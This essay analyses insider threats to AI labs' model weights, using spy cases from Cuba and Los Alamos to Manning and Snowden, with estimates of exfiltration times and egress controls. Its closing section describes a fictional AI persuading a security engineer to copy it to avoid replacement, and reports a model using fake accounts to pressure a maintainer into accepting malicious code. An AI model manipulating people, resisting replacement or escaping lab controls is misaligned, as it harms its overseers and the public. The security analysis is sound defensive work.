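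In July 2010 a judge sentenced Kendall to life without parole and Gwendolyn to 81 months. They also agreed to forfeit $1.7 million, the amount he had earned from the State Department while deceiving it. Kendall told the court they had meant no harm to any American and had only wanted to help Cubans defend their revolution. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Analyst sentenced for spying for Cuba*, the judge answered that nobody can know what stolen secrets will lead to and that someone "could be killed." Gwendolyn died in 2015, and Kendall died in a prison medical center in March 2026.

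### Victor Manuel Rocha

Rocha rose higher than the others, but much less is known about what he did. Born in Colombia, he became an American citizen in 1978 and joined the State Department in 1981. When he pleaded guilty, he admitted that he had been a Cuban agent since 1973, according to the Justice Department. He was living in Chile around that time, but the details of his recruitment are not public. Little is publicly known about how he came to his beliefs, though there is little doubt that he held them. In conversations the FBI recorded decades later, he called the United States "the enemy" and said that conviction had given him the self-discipline to keep going.

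In 1994 and 1995 Rocha worked on the National Security Council, which advises the president, and had special responsibility for Cuba. He then spent two years as the second most senior American diplomat in Havana, and later became ambassador to Bolivia. After leaving the State Department in 2002, he advised the head of the US military command whose area includes Cuba.

We don't know which secrets he passed, if any. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and neither charge requires proof that he handed over classified information. Salomon and Mustian noted in *Former US ambassador sentenced to 15 years in prison* that the plea agreement left questions about his betrayal unanswered. He may have been as useful for his influence as for his information. He told the undercover agent that his first priority had been to stop Washington from doing anything that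 might endanger Cuba's leaders or the revolution. Searching bags and monitoring downloads would not stop an official from giving slanted advice.

The government asked Rocha directly about foreign ties several times. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Haley (2023), lists false answers he gave in 1981, 1991, 1994 and 1999. In 1994, for example, when the FBI was vetting him for the National Security Council, he denied any contact with Cuban nationals. He also hid his politics better than Montes or Myers did, by pretending to be right-wing, so a colleague looking for Cuban sympathizers would have had no reason to suspect him first.

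Sometime before November 2022, the FBI received information that Rocha was a Cuban agent, from a source Haley does not name. An undercover FBI employee then sent him a WhatsApp message offering news from "your friends in Havana." Rocha took a roundabout route to their first meeting and watched the place from a distance, as he had been trained to do. But once he arrived, he spoke freely about nearly 40 years of work for Cuba. His precautions might have helped him notice someone following him, but they could not reveal that the man he had come to meet worked for the FBI.

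Prosecutors charged him in December 2023, when he was 73. In April 2024 he pleaded guilty and was sentenced the same day to 15 years in prison, the maximum for his crimes, and a $500,000 fine. He must also give up his State Department pension and help the government assess the damage.

### What the cases have in common

| | Montes | Kendall Myers | Rocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 1984 | 1979 | By 1973 |
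| Job or clearance that gave useful access | 1985 | 1985 | 1981 |
| Arrested | 2001 | 2009 | 2023 |
| Years from recruitment to arrest | Almost 17 | 30 | About 50 |
| First firm lead | FBI search for an unknown Cuban agent | Cuban radio messages | Information from an undisclosed source |

All three were committed to Cuba before they had the access that made them valuable. This is unusual, judging by Project Slammer, and it means there was already something for the checks to find when they applied for their jobs or clearances. The checks missed it because they relied heavily on the applicants' own answers and on people who knew only what the applicants chose to show them.

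Their employers thought highly of them. DIA gave Montes several awards, one signed by the head of American intelligence, and Rocha became an ambassador. A spy who needs better access has good reason to work hard, so glowing reviews are weak evidence of loyalty. Most people who do well at work are simply good at their jobs, so such reviews aren't evidence of disloyalty either.

The opinions they expressed were also a poor guide to who was spying. Montes learned to keep quiet, Myers criticized his government in public, and Rocha pretended to hold the opposite views. A security officer who treated dissent as a warning sign would have missed Rocha and wasted time on many of Myers's loyal colleagues.

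None of them had unexplained wealth. At least two generally took only as much at a time as they could remember or write down, so there were few stolen papers for a guard to find and no large transfers for a computer system to flag. Rocha also told the undercover agent that he memorized things and wrote nothing down.

We should be careful about treating these features as a profile of the patient insider. According to the Inspector General, Cuba generally recruited people through ideology rather than money, so some of the similarities may only reflect its choice of agents. There is also no comparison group, and many ideological spies who worked carefully and impressed their bosses may have been caught within months.

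No routine check exposed any of the three. The only coworker known to have reported any of them correctly suspected Montes, but the inquiry that followed cleared her. The decisive leads came through the FBI, and in the Myers case they came from intercepted messages that an ordinary employer could not have obtained. A company in the same position would probably depend on a government tip, and might learn only that an unnamed person once took a particular trip. DIA could match Montes to such clues because it still had her travel vouchers, but the passenger records that might have led the FBI to her years earlier no longer existed.

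## What do the scientists who leaked the atomic bomb show about belief among researchers?

The three spies for Cuba worked in intelligence and policy. Unlike an AI researcher who leaked model weights, none of them had helped create what they gave away. The closest precedent for researchers leaking their own work is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, Britain and Canada built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) names four people who spied for the Soviet Union at the project's design laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. David Greenglass was a machinist and Oscar Seborer a technician. The other two, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were physicists.

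Fuchs acted out of faith in the Soviet Union. Hall said he acted out of fear of what the United States might do if nobody else had the bomb. The espionage historian John Earl Haynes sees the same two motives among the atomic spies generally, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain from the Nazis in 1933. The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case* says the British knew about his politics from a Gestapo report and other sources. When the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted his help with Britain's atomic research, officials at first instructed Peierls to tell Fuchs as little as possible. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* quotes Peierls's recollection that Fuchs got a full clearance "in due course" and started work in May 1941. By 1942 he had offered his services to the Soviet Union.

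Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and part of his confession appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. At first he had meant only to tell the Russians that the work was going on, but he agreed to supply details when they asked. In another passage, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *William Skardon*, he recalled his "complete confidence in Russian policy" and his belief that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight to the death.

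Fuchs moved to New York in December 1943 and to Los Alamos in August 1944. No American agency vetted him. According to the FBI's 1950 summary, General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted an assurance that British security had cleared all the visiting scientists. A 1943 agreement barred the FBI from investigating anyone on the project unless military intelligence asked it to. When Fuchs returned in November 1947 for a conference on which atomic secrets to declassify, the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission again accepted Britain's assurance about him.

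After his conviction, Fuchs told Michael Perrin, a British atomic official, what he had passed on, and the FBI summary reproduces Perrin's notes. The material included fairly complete theory for gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, Fuchs handed over a detailed written description of the plutonium bomb, and in 1947 he added a note on the hydrogen bomb. He did all this in about a dozen meetings over seven years. Ana Montes probably had more than 200 meetings, but a few pages from Fuchs could contain the results of years of research.

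Fuchs's colleagues suspected nothing. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, had thought him absolutely loyal. Another physicist, Martin Deutsch, told the FBI that almost every scientist at Los Alamos discussed whether to tell the Russians about the bomb. Some argued that scientists should do it themselves if the US government would not. Fuchs was the only scientist Deutsch knew who stayed out of these discussions.

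Security officers were more worried about the people who spoke up. When Groves handed over the project, he warned his civilian successor about employees of doubtful loyalty. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Groves probably meant people like Leo Szilard, who dissented openly.

Fuchs's faith did not last. At Harwell, Britain's atomic research center, he became uneasy about the information he was giving away and began to hold some of it back. He last passed on information in early 1949, more than three years after giving the Soviet Union his description of the plutonium bomb.

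### Theodore Hall

Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard student when the Manhattan Project hired him without telling him what he would work on. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* describes how, as the German army retreated that summer, he came to fear that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. In October he went to New York on the pretext of spending his 19th birthday with his family. He and his former roommate, Saville Sax, each looked for a Soviet agent and found one.

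A background check at hiring could hardly have stopped Hall. At Harvard he had already worried that the United States was keeping a new weapon from its Soviet ally, but he did not yet know what the weapon was and had no plan to act.

Hall first handed over a report that listed the leading staff at Los Alamos and what each was working on, according to an American intelligence memo published by the Rosenberg Fund for Children. Later in 1944 he gave Sax a written description of implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives, and he passed on more details twice in 1945, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*. The article draws on *Bombshell*, a 1997 book about Hall by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who believe that the Soviets learned about implosion from Hall before Fuchs told them.

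### How the cables exposed them, and why Hall went free

Soviet intelligence officers in New York reported to Moscow by telegram. They turned words into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad that only the sender and receiver had. Nobody can break this cipher if the sender uses each page only once, but the Soviet Union reused some pages. According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019), American codebreakers could eventually read 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, compared with 1.8% of those from 1942. Both physicists were passing secrets in the United States in 1944.

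Fuchs appeared in the cables under the cover names Rest and Charles. Investigators knew that Rest had passed on a certain document in June 1944. In August 1949 the FBI obtained the document from the Atomic Energy Commission and found that Fuchs had written it. But the American and British governments wanted to keep the codebreaking secret, so prosecutors needed other evidence. According to The National Archives, his conviction rested solely on his confession. In March 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The three governments had suspended their talks on atomic cooperation when police arrested him, according to the British government historians' *What's the Context?* (2020).

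Hall was easier to identify because the first cable about him spelled out his name, but he was harder to convict. In March 1951 FBI agents questioned him and Sax separately for three hours, and neither confessed. The usual explanation, given in the Washington Examiner's *OUTED FROM THE COLD*, is that many of the spies in the cables escaped trial because the government would not reveal the codebreaking in court and charged only those against whom it could find independent evidence.

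The Nation finds this unconvincing. Moscow already knew about the codebreaking from William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked alongside the codebreakers, and prosecutors had convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg without mentioning it. The Nation suggests that the Air Force protected Hall because his brother Edward was designing engines for its missiles. The Air Force did promote Edward soon after the FBI interviewed him, but there is no known order to drop the case. The lack of a confession or a witness seems enough to explain why Hall was not prosecuted.

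Roy Glauber, a physicist who had roomed with Hall at Harvard and worked with him at Los Alamos, may have known about Hall's contact with the Soviets. According to The Nation, Hall told Glauber in 1944 that he had met a Soviet agent. When the FBI asked in 1966, Glauber denied knowing anything about it.

### Was Hall right to fear a monopoly?

In 1997 Hall wrote that he had worried in 1944 about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He presumably thought that hard times could bring a reckless government to power. A country that alone has such a powerful weapon may be tempted to use it or threaten to, and a second country with the same weapon could deter it. The American government was unlikely to share the bomb voluntarily. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about it, and the FBI began watching Bohr.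 On this reasoning, somebody who knew the secret had to pass it to the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally.

The Nation defends Hall by citing declassified documents, which show that American officials made serious plans in the late 1940s for a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union, using the hundreds of bombs they expected to have by 1951. It also points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

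Neither of these settles the matter. Military staffs prepare for many wars that their governments never start, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years when it alone had the bomb. Hall's defenders could reply that it had too few bombs then to be sure of winning. The long absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence, because nuclear war might have been avoided even if the Soviets had built their bomb a few years later without help. Hall expected the standoff to lead to a ban on nuclear weapons, but even The Nation concedes that he was mistaken and that a costly arms race followed.

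Even if Hall's fear was reasonable, the decision to leak was not his to make. He acted in secret at 19, could not take the information back, and had no say over what Stalin did with it. When many people share a worry and any one of them can act on it alone, the result depends on whoever is boldest, however sensible the rest may be. Two other physicists responded without taking the choice away from everyone else. Bohr, who shared Hall's concern, lobbied the president, and Joseph Rotblat left the project.

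### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

Groves tried to prevent leaks through compartmentalization. In his memoir, quoted on the blog Isegoria (2025), he wrote that each member of the project understood his own part, "that, and nothing more." Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Scientists rebelled because they were used to exchanging ideas freely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia and argued that the laboratory could not solve its hardest problems without them. Carr writes that technicians at Los Alamos still received only the information their tasks required, while the scientific staff had broader access.

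The Los Alamos spies provide a rough test of how much this mattered. Seborer worked on the electronics that fired the detonators, and Carr thinks Seborer probably could not have obtained critical design records from other divisions. Greenglass knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how workers cast them. Fuchs attended technical meetings across the laboratory and knew something about every major part of its work. The comparison is imperfect because Fuchs was also a brilliant physicist and would have understood more of whatever he saw.

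Much of what Fuchs and Hall passed on came from their own work, so no rule could have kept it from them. Fuchs had helped develop the theory of both implosion and the gaseous diffusion plant, and he had written the document that exposed him. Hall was working on implosion when he described it to the Soviets.

Other information leaked because the laboratory shared it openly among its staff. A stricter rule might have kept a 19-year-old from learning what all the senior staff were doing. Fuchs's note on the hydrogen bomb drew on a summary of lectures that the physicist Enrico Fermi had given at Los Alamos. But keeping Fuchs out of those lectures might not have helped for long, because by April 1946 he was working on the hydrogen bomb himself and had submitted a joint invention for it with the mathematician John von Neumann.

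The barriers between sites seem to have worked better. According to an assessment in the FBI summary, British scientists at Los Alamos could only infer the chemistry used at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State. Fuchs told Perrin that he had little practical knowledge of gaseous diffusion and had given the Soviets only the theory.

### How much time did the leaks save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American officials had predicted. Albright and Kunstel estimate that Fuchs and Hall together sped up the bomb by two to five years. Other historians credit Fuchs with speeding it up by one or two years. All such estimates depend on a guess about how long Soviet scientists would have taken on their own.

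They also depend on what was holding the program back. Carr considers producing enriched uranium or plutonium arguably the hardest part of making a bomb. A stolen design would have saved the Soviets a lot of time if the design was what delayed them, but little if they had to wait for plutonium anyway, since they could have worked out their own design in the meantime.

How far the Soviets trusted what they received also matters. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that early reports of Western atomic research were a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Checking a stolen design takes time, which reduces the time saved by stealing it. Hall was useful even where he repeated what Fuchs had reported, because two independent sources are more believable than one.

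Some of the work the leaks saved is almost impossible to measure, because nobody can count the failed experiments that Soviet scientists never had to run. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs could have helped the Soviets most by telling them which lines of research to ignore. But the leaks probably made some difference. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet bomb scientists, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs.

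### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Like a frontier lab, Los Alamos employed a small group of experts who believed they were in a race and worried about what their work would do to the world. Four known spies among a few thousand workers in under three years is hundreds of times the rate among Americans with security clearances since 1990. This rate is not a forecast for AI labs, because communism was an established movement with its own intelligence services, and the Soviet Union was fighting on the same side as the United States. But Los Alamos is an extreme example of how far a popular cause can push spying above its usual rate.

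The same history shows how seldom people act on such beliefs. If Deutsch was right, nearly every scientist at Los Alamos discussed telling the Russians, yet only two physicists there are known to have done it. Almost everyone except Fuchs dissented openly, so, as in the Cuban cases, open dissent was a poor guide to who would leak.

The scientists at Los Alamos were doing secret government work in wartime and could not take their concerns to the public. Employees of a private AI company can resign, criticize it openly or go to a regulator. Someone with Hall's worries therefore has more options to try before leaking anything, although these would not have satisfied a committed believer like Fuchs.

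The biggest difference is that Fuchs and Hall leaked knowledge, which the Soviet Union still needed factories, reactors and about four years to turn into a bomb, while a thief could run stolen weights almost at once on rented or purchased computers. In that respect atomic secrets were more like a lab's training methods than its weights. Researchers have to know the methods they are developing, just as Fuchs had to know about implosion, but few of them need to be able to copy the weights. A lab therefore has a better chance of protecting its weights than Groves had of keeping the bomb's design from Fuchs.

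Hall's argument is also weaker when applied to weights. He gave the design to one government and counted on two countries deterring each other. An employee who posted weights online would give them to everyone, including people no threat would deter. Secretly sending them to a single rival government would be closer to what Hall did, but any balance this created might last only until the lab finished its next model.

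## Does patience help someone who wants to leak model weights?

Ana Montes went undetected for as long as she did partly because she could memorize secrets a few at a time. An insider who wants a frontier model's weights can't work this way, because they need an entire enormous file before newer models overtake the one they're stealing.

### How weights differ from documents

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Someone who had memorized the weights and recited one every second would need about 32,000 years to finish.

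Even a very large theft of documents can involve far less data than the model. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables, according to the military appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning*, published by FindLaw. If the average cable were 10,000 characters long, they would total 2.5 gigabytes, or one four-hundredth of the model's size.

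Documents also keep their value when a thief gets only some of them. One of Manning's larger files was corrupt and she could not send everything, but anyone could still read the cables that got through. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes, without testing it, that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is reasonable, because a model's answers depend on its parts working together.

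This affects how much a lab gains by catching someone late. If the FBI had arrested Montes after eight years instead of 16, it would have kept perhaps half of her secrets from Cuba. A lab may save nearly everything by stopping a transfer of weights when it is 90% complete, but it saves nothing if it discovers the transfer a day after it ends.

### How long a transfer takes

A terabyte is a million megabytes (MB), so the time needed to send it out over a network is a million MB divided by the transfer rate. The table also lists two disadvantages of taking longer.

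| Speed | Time to move one terabyte | Chance of finishing unnoticed, if the chance of discovery is 1% a day | Fall in the cost of matching the model's test scores meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB a second | 28 hours | 99% | 1% |
| 1 MB a second | 12 days | 89% | 8% |
| 0.1 MB a second | 116 days | 31% | 56% |

The third column uses a formula from Brown and colleagues. If the chance of discovery is *p* each day and the transfer takes *T* days, the chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The 1% daily chance is only an illustration. At 5% a day, the chance of finishing a 116-day transfer unnoticed falls to about 0.3%. The value of *p* would not be the same in every row, because a fast transfer is easier to spot than a slow one. But a thief who slows down gives the lab more days to notice, and a lab can force slower speeds with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a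 given time.

Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing the file could cut the time an attacker needs from months to days. The times in the table also apply only to transfers over a network. An employee who could attach a storage drive would need far less time, so a limit on network traffic does little good without equally strict rules about drives.

### How fast weights lose value

The last column of the table comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later,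 another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of matching a level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, and that is the level a thief would want. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, the cost of matching a new model would fall by about three-quarters during a 116-day transfer.

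Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted AI companies' posted prices for model quality and found that they fell by only about 50% a year, which would mean about a fifth over 116 days. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate more text to do the same job.

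These figures are only an indirect measure of what stolen weights are worth. They suggest how soon others will be able to get similar performance cheaply, which is a reasonable guide to how long a thief would have an advantage. Labs also release new models every few months, and Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An insider who spent 116 days on a transfer might well finish after the lab had replaced the model.

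How much a model's age matters depends on who receives the weights. A rival lab or a foreign government that wants to catch up needs a recent model, ideally one that the developer uses internally but hasn't released. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can make do with an older one, since it can still help with the same dangerous tasks. But they gain less from the theft as the weights of comparable models become free to download. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best freely downloadable models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. An old frontier model might still be better for some harmful purposes, because models with similar test scores can differ in other abilities.

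An insider who needs three years to get access loses nothing by waiting, because by then there will be a better model to take. Delay is a disadvantage only once copying has begun, or if the insider holds on to a copied model.

### Manning and Snowden

Manning and Edward Snowden are closer precedents for a leak of weights than Montes is. Both had legitimate access, copied material in bulk over months, and did it for a cause.

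#### Chelsea Manning

Manning joined the Army in 2007. Her training covered protecting secrets in detail, and in June 2008 she made her own slide show warning against posting sensitive information on the internet. Herbig writes that the Army had seen signs that Manning was seriously troubled but sent her to Iraq anyway because it was so short of capable analysts. She arrived on October 11, 2009. The appeal court noted that, by all accounts, she was excellent at her job for someone of her rank and experience.

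Within about three months she had copied six years of battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. In January 2010, while on leave in Maryland, she sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that published secret documents without naming its sources. She later sent a video of a helicopter attack, about 700 assessments of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, and diplomatic cables. She was still copying files in mid-May, so the whole episode took less than five months.

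Nobody on the base caught her. On May 20 she began telling a hacker online what she had done, and five days later he reported her to the authorities. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, but President Obama shortened the sentence and she went free in May 2017.

When the hacker asked why she had not sold the material to Russia or China, Manning replied that it "belongs in the public domain." According to Herbig, she had lost faith in the war, partly because her supervisor took no interest in corruption she had found in the Iraqi police. She had also been shocked by the video of a 2007 attack that killed two Reuters journalists and about 12 Iraqi civilians.

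Manning called herself a whistleblower. Herbig disagrees, arguing that Manning had no specific misconduct in mind. That objection seems too harsh for the video, which showed a single event that someone could investigate, but it is fair for the cables, because Manning took far more of them than she could have read.

The Army already had rules that should have stopped much of this, but it relied on people to follow them. Manning had signed a promise not to put unapproved software on the secret network, then used an unapproved program to download the cables in bulk. By her own account, people in her unit routinely watched films and copied files to discs at their desks, so one more disc attracted no attention. Blocking unapproved software and controlling discs would probably have prevented most of the leak. An alert for large downloads might have caught the cables but could easily have missed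 the battlefield reports, since downloading those was part of her job.

#### Edward Snowden

Snowden had more time to prepare. He joined the CIA as an employee in 2006. In 2009 he became a systems administrator at National Security Agency (NSA) sites, working for a contractor that Dell soon took over. He moved to the agency's center in Hawaii at the end of March 2012. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says he began copying files in bulk on July 12 of that year, while Herbig puts the start in April.

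He kept copying documents for about ten months. In late March 2013 he took a job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, to get access to more documents, and he removed many of those too. On May 19 he flew to Hong Kong. His employer did not start looking for him until June 3, and the first newspaper story appeared two days later.

We don't know exactly how many documents Snowden took. The House Intelligence Committee says 1.5 million, and Herbig cites an estimate of 1.7 million. The journalist Barton Gellman, who received some of the files, objected in a reply for The Century Foundation that intelligence chiefs had only ever guessed at the number. One of them said the NSA could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1% of the committee's total.

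Snowden said that his only motive was "to inform the public as to that which is done in their name." The committee doubted this. He began copying two weeks after a reprimand for an angry email, and eight months before the congressional testimony that he later called his breaking point. The committee also concluded that most of the documents had nothing to do with anyone's privacy. Gellman, who is not neutral either, replied that the committee had several facts about Snowden's life wrong, including his high school diploma. Those errors would weaken its claim that he was a liar, but they would not change when the copying began. Snowden may well have had both a quarrel at work and a sincere belief.

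Part of what Snowden revealed was a real abuse, the NSA's mass collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court ruled illegal in 2015. He said he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this, or of any complaint about surveillance to an inspector general or to Congress. A whistleblower could have reported the phone records collection without also taking a huge archive of military secrets.

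The NSA missed several chances to notice Snowden. The people who reviewed his background in 2011 never reached his supervisors at the CIA, where one manager had recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior in about seven months. In Hawaii, a fellow administrator saw that he was using an unusual amount of storage and asked why, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his work. Moving large numbers of files was part of his job, so his copying set off no alerts.

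The House Intelligence Committee thought that fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. It named automatic detection of bulk downloading, a block on removable drives for people who did not need them, and a rule requiring two people for any transfer to such a drive. The NSA was slow to adopt the two-person rule even after the leak. All three measures would work at least as well for model weights, because few employees have a reason to export a complete model, whereas Snowden had a reason to move files every day.

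Manning began leaking within months of reaching her post, so a thief with broad access needs little patience. Both leaks came to light only because the leaker talked or the press published the material.

### Where patience pays

Patience is most useful for getting access. At a lab that met RAND's benchmark, only 20 people could copy the weights, and a new employee would probably need years of good work to become one of them. Kendall Myers waited more than 20 years for a full-time post as an intelligence analyst. But waiting is risky because the lab may tighten its controls, the employee may lose the job, and beliefs can fade, as they did for Klaus Fuchs.

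People also learn how the defenses work as they spend time in a job. Montes planned around her agency's bag searches and computer monitoring, and Snowden knew which activity the NSA recorded. At a lab, the security engineers and administrators who run the monitoring learn the most about the defenses, so a patient insider would have good reason to want one of their jobs. A lab that checks only its researchers would overlook the people best placed to hide a theft.

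An insider can also help an outside attacker without copying anything. They could give a foreign intelligence service a list of a frontier lab's leading staff and their projects, which the service could use to decide whom to approach or whose account to attack. Theodore Hall gave the Soviets a similar list from Los Alamos. The insider could memorize the list, and the lab might treat the theft that followed as an ordinary break-in and never look for an accomplice. An insider who stays for years is more useful for this, because staff and systems change and the service would need fresh information.

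A patient insider's best target may be information that keeps changing, rather than the weights. Lawrence Franklin, an Iran specialist at the Pentagon, disagreed with American policy and wanted Israel to press for a tougher one. For five years from 1999, Herbig writes, he met two pro-Israel lobbyists and Israeli embassy officials in places like coffee shops and restaurants and told them about secret policy discussions. The FBI did not learn of this until 2003. Because the policy kept developing, Franklin always had something new to tell them, and he passed on most of it in conversation.

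A lab's training methods are more like Franklin's secrets than a weight file, because an employee can pass on many of them in conversation, with no large transfer for the lab to notice. These methods may also be growing more valuable. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks. Someone who stayed at a lab for five years could pass on each improvement as colleagues discovered it.

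A lab's methods are most useful to a government or rival company that trains its own models. They can't replace the weights for someone who wants to make a model available to everyone. A long career at a lab would therefore help a spy more than a public leaker, who needs access to the weights only once.

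## Which beliefs could move an AI lab employee, and what has happened so far?

Communism gave the atomic spies both a cause and a government that wanted their secrets. No single movement gives AI researchers both, but at least five beliefs could make leaking weights seem right to someone at a lab. All five are lawful to hold, and people who hold them rarely leak anything. There seems to be no public survey of frontier lab staff on these beliefs, so the evidence of how common they are comes from open letters, surveys of the wider field and individual cases.

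### Loyalty to another country

An employee loyal to another country, even one who wishes the United States no harm, may believe that their country will be poorer and easier to push around if a few American companies control the best AI. With the weights, that country's government could run and study a frontier model without anyone's permission.

Foreign ties are very common in AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 earned their first degree in China, slightly more than earned theirs in the United States. A foreign degree is not evidence of disloyalty, and investigators who start from someone's origins can make serious mistakes. The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin during the first Trump administration.

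The OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 may have acted on this belief, but his motive is unknown. The criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with any recordings (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to hide more recorders around the building, but no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors stressed his resources and ties to Saudi Arabia (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*), and he had a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Those facts are relevant to whether he might flee, but they don't show why he planted a recorder, if he did.

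### Openness and the fear of concentrated power

People who want open models argue that a model trained on the public's writing should not belong to one company, that outsiders can check a model properly only if they have its weights, and that openly shared software has served the world well for decades. This view is mainstream. The French lab Mistral has built its reputation partly on releasing weights, and some people at more closed labs hold the view too. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. That August OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone could download.

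The fear of concentrated power starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. If a single company or government controlled AI that could do those jobs, it would no longer need their consent. Theodore Hall had a similar fear about an American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

Some people inside AI labs also worry about AI concentrating power. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power," and emails released in a lawsuit show that two of its founders worried in 2017 that Elon Musk could gain complete control of the technology. There is less evidence about ordinary staff. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts, but someone can object to military customers without fearing a monopoly.

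Beliefs about openness and the balance of power lead more directly to leaking the weights than the others do, because putting the file online would seem to achieve what the believer wants. A leak would make the model open, but the case that it would balance power is much weaker. The lab would keep its data centers, staff and next model, while most people could not afford to run many copies of the old one. Other large companies and governments would gain the most, and they may be the ones the leaker was afraid of.

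### Alarm about safety

Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill or disempower everyone and that the labs are moving too fast to prevent it. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Many of them worked at universities rather than labs.

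Some lab staff have publicly expressed concern about the risks of AI. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for the right to warn about these risks. Later that year, more than 100 current and former staff of leading labs supported a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models. Because people choose whether to sign such letters, we can't infer from these numbers what share of staff agree.

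Someone who thinks a model is dangerous has a strong reason not to leak its weights, because a leak would put the model permanently beyond the lab's safeguards. They are more likely to pass on test results or internal plans. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for allegedly sharing sensitive details with an outside testing group. An alarmed employee might still leak the weights so that independent experts could examine a model the lab would not let them test. They could also be deceived into leaking them, as in RAND's example of a foreign service that pretends to have a plan for slowing AI down.

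### Attachment to a model

The fifth belief is that a model matters in itself, because the employee has grown fond of it or thinks it can suffer. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) includes a fictional scenario in which Marcus, a lab's co-founder and lead security engineer, comes to rely on an internal AI for emotional support. When the AI tells him it is sad about being replaced by a newer version, he decides to save a copy. His position lets him weaken the company's network controls, and a colleague who trusts him approves a transfer that looks like disaster planning. The lab later finds that the model is badly misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions, but can no longer recover Marcus's copy.

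Levy and colleagues also describe a hypothetical scenario in which a few key employees act because they believe an AI is sentient and deserves to be free. They showed this scenario and four others to eight experts, who disagreed so much about the risks that nearly every scenario came first on one expert's list and last on another's. The survey is too small to settle how worried a lab should be.

Parts of this scenario have happened. During a British government test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed after a bystander noticed. Winning a security chief's affection would be much harder than deceiving a stranger about code.

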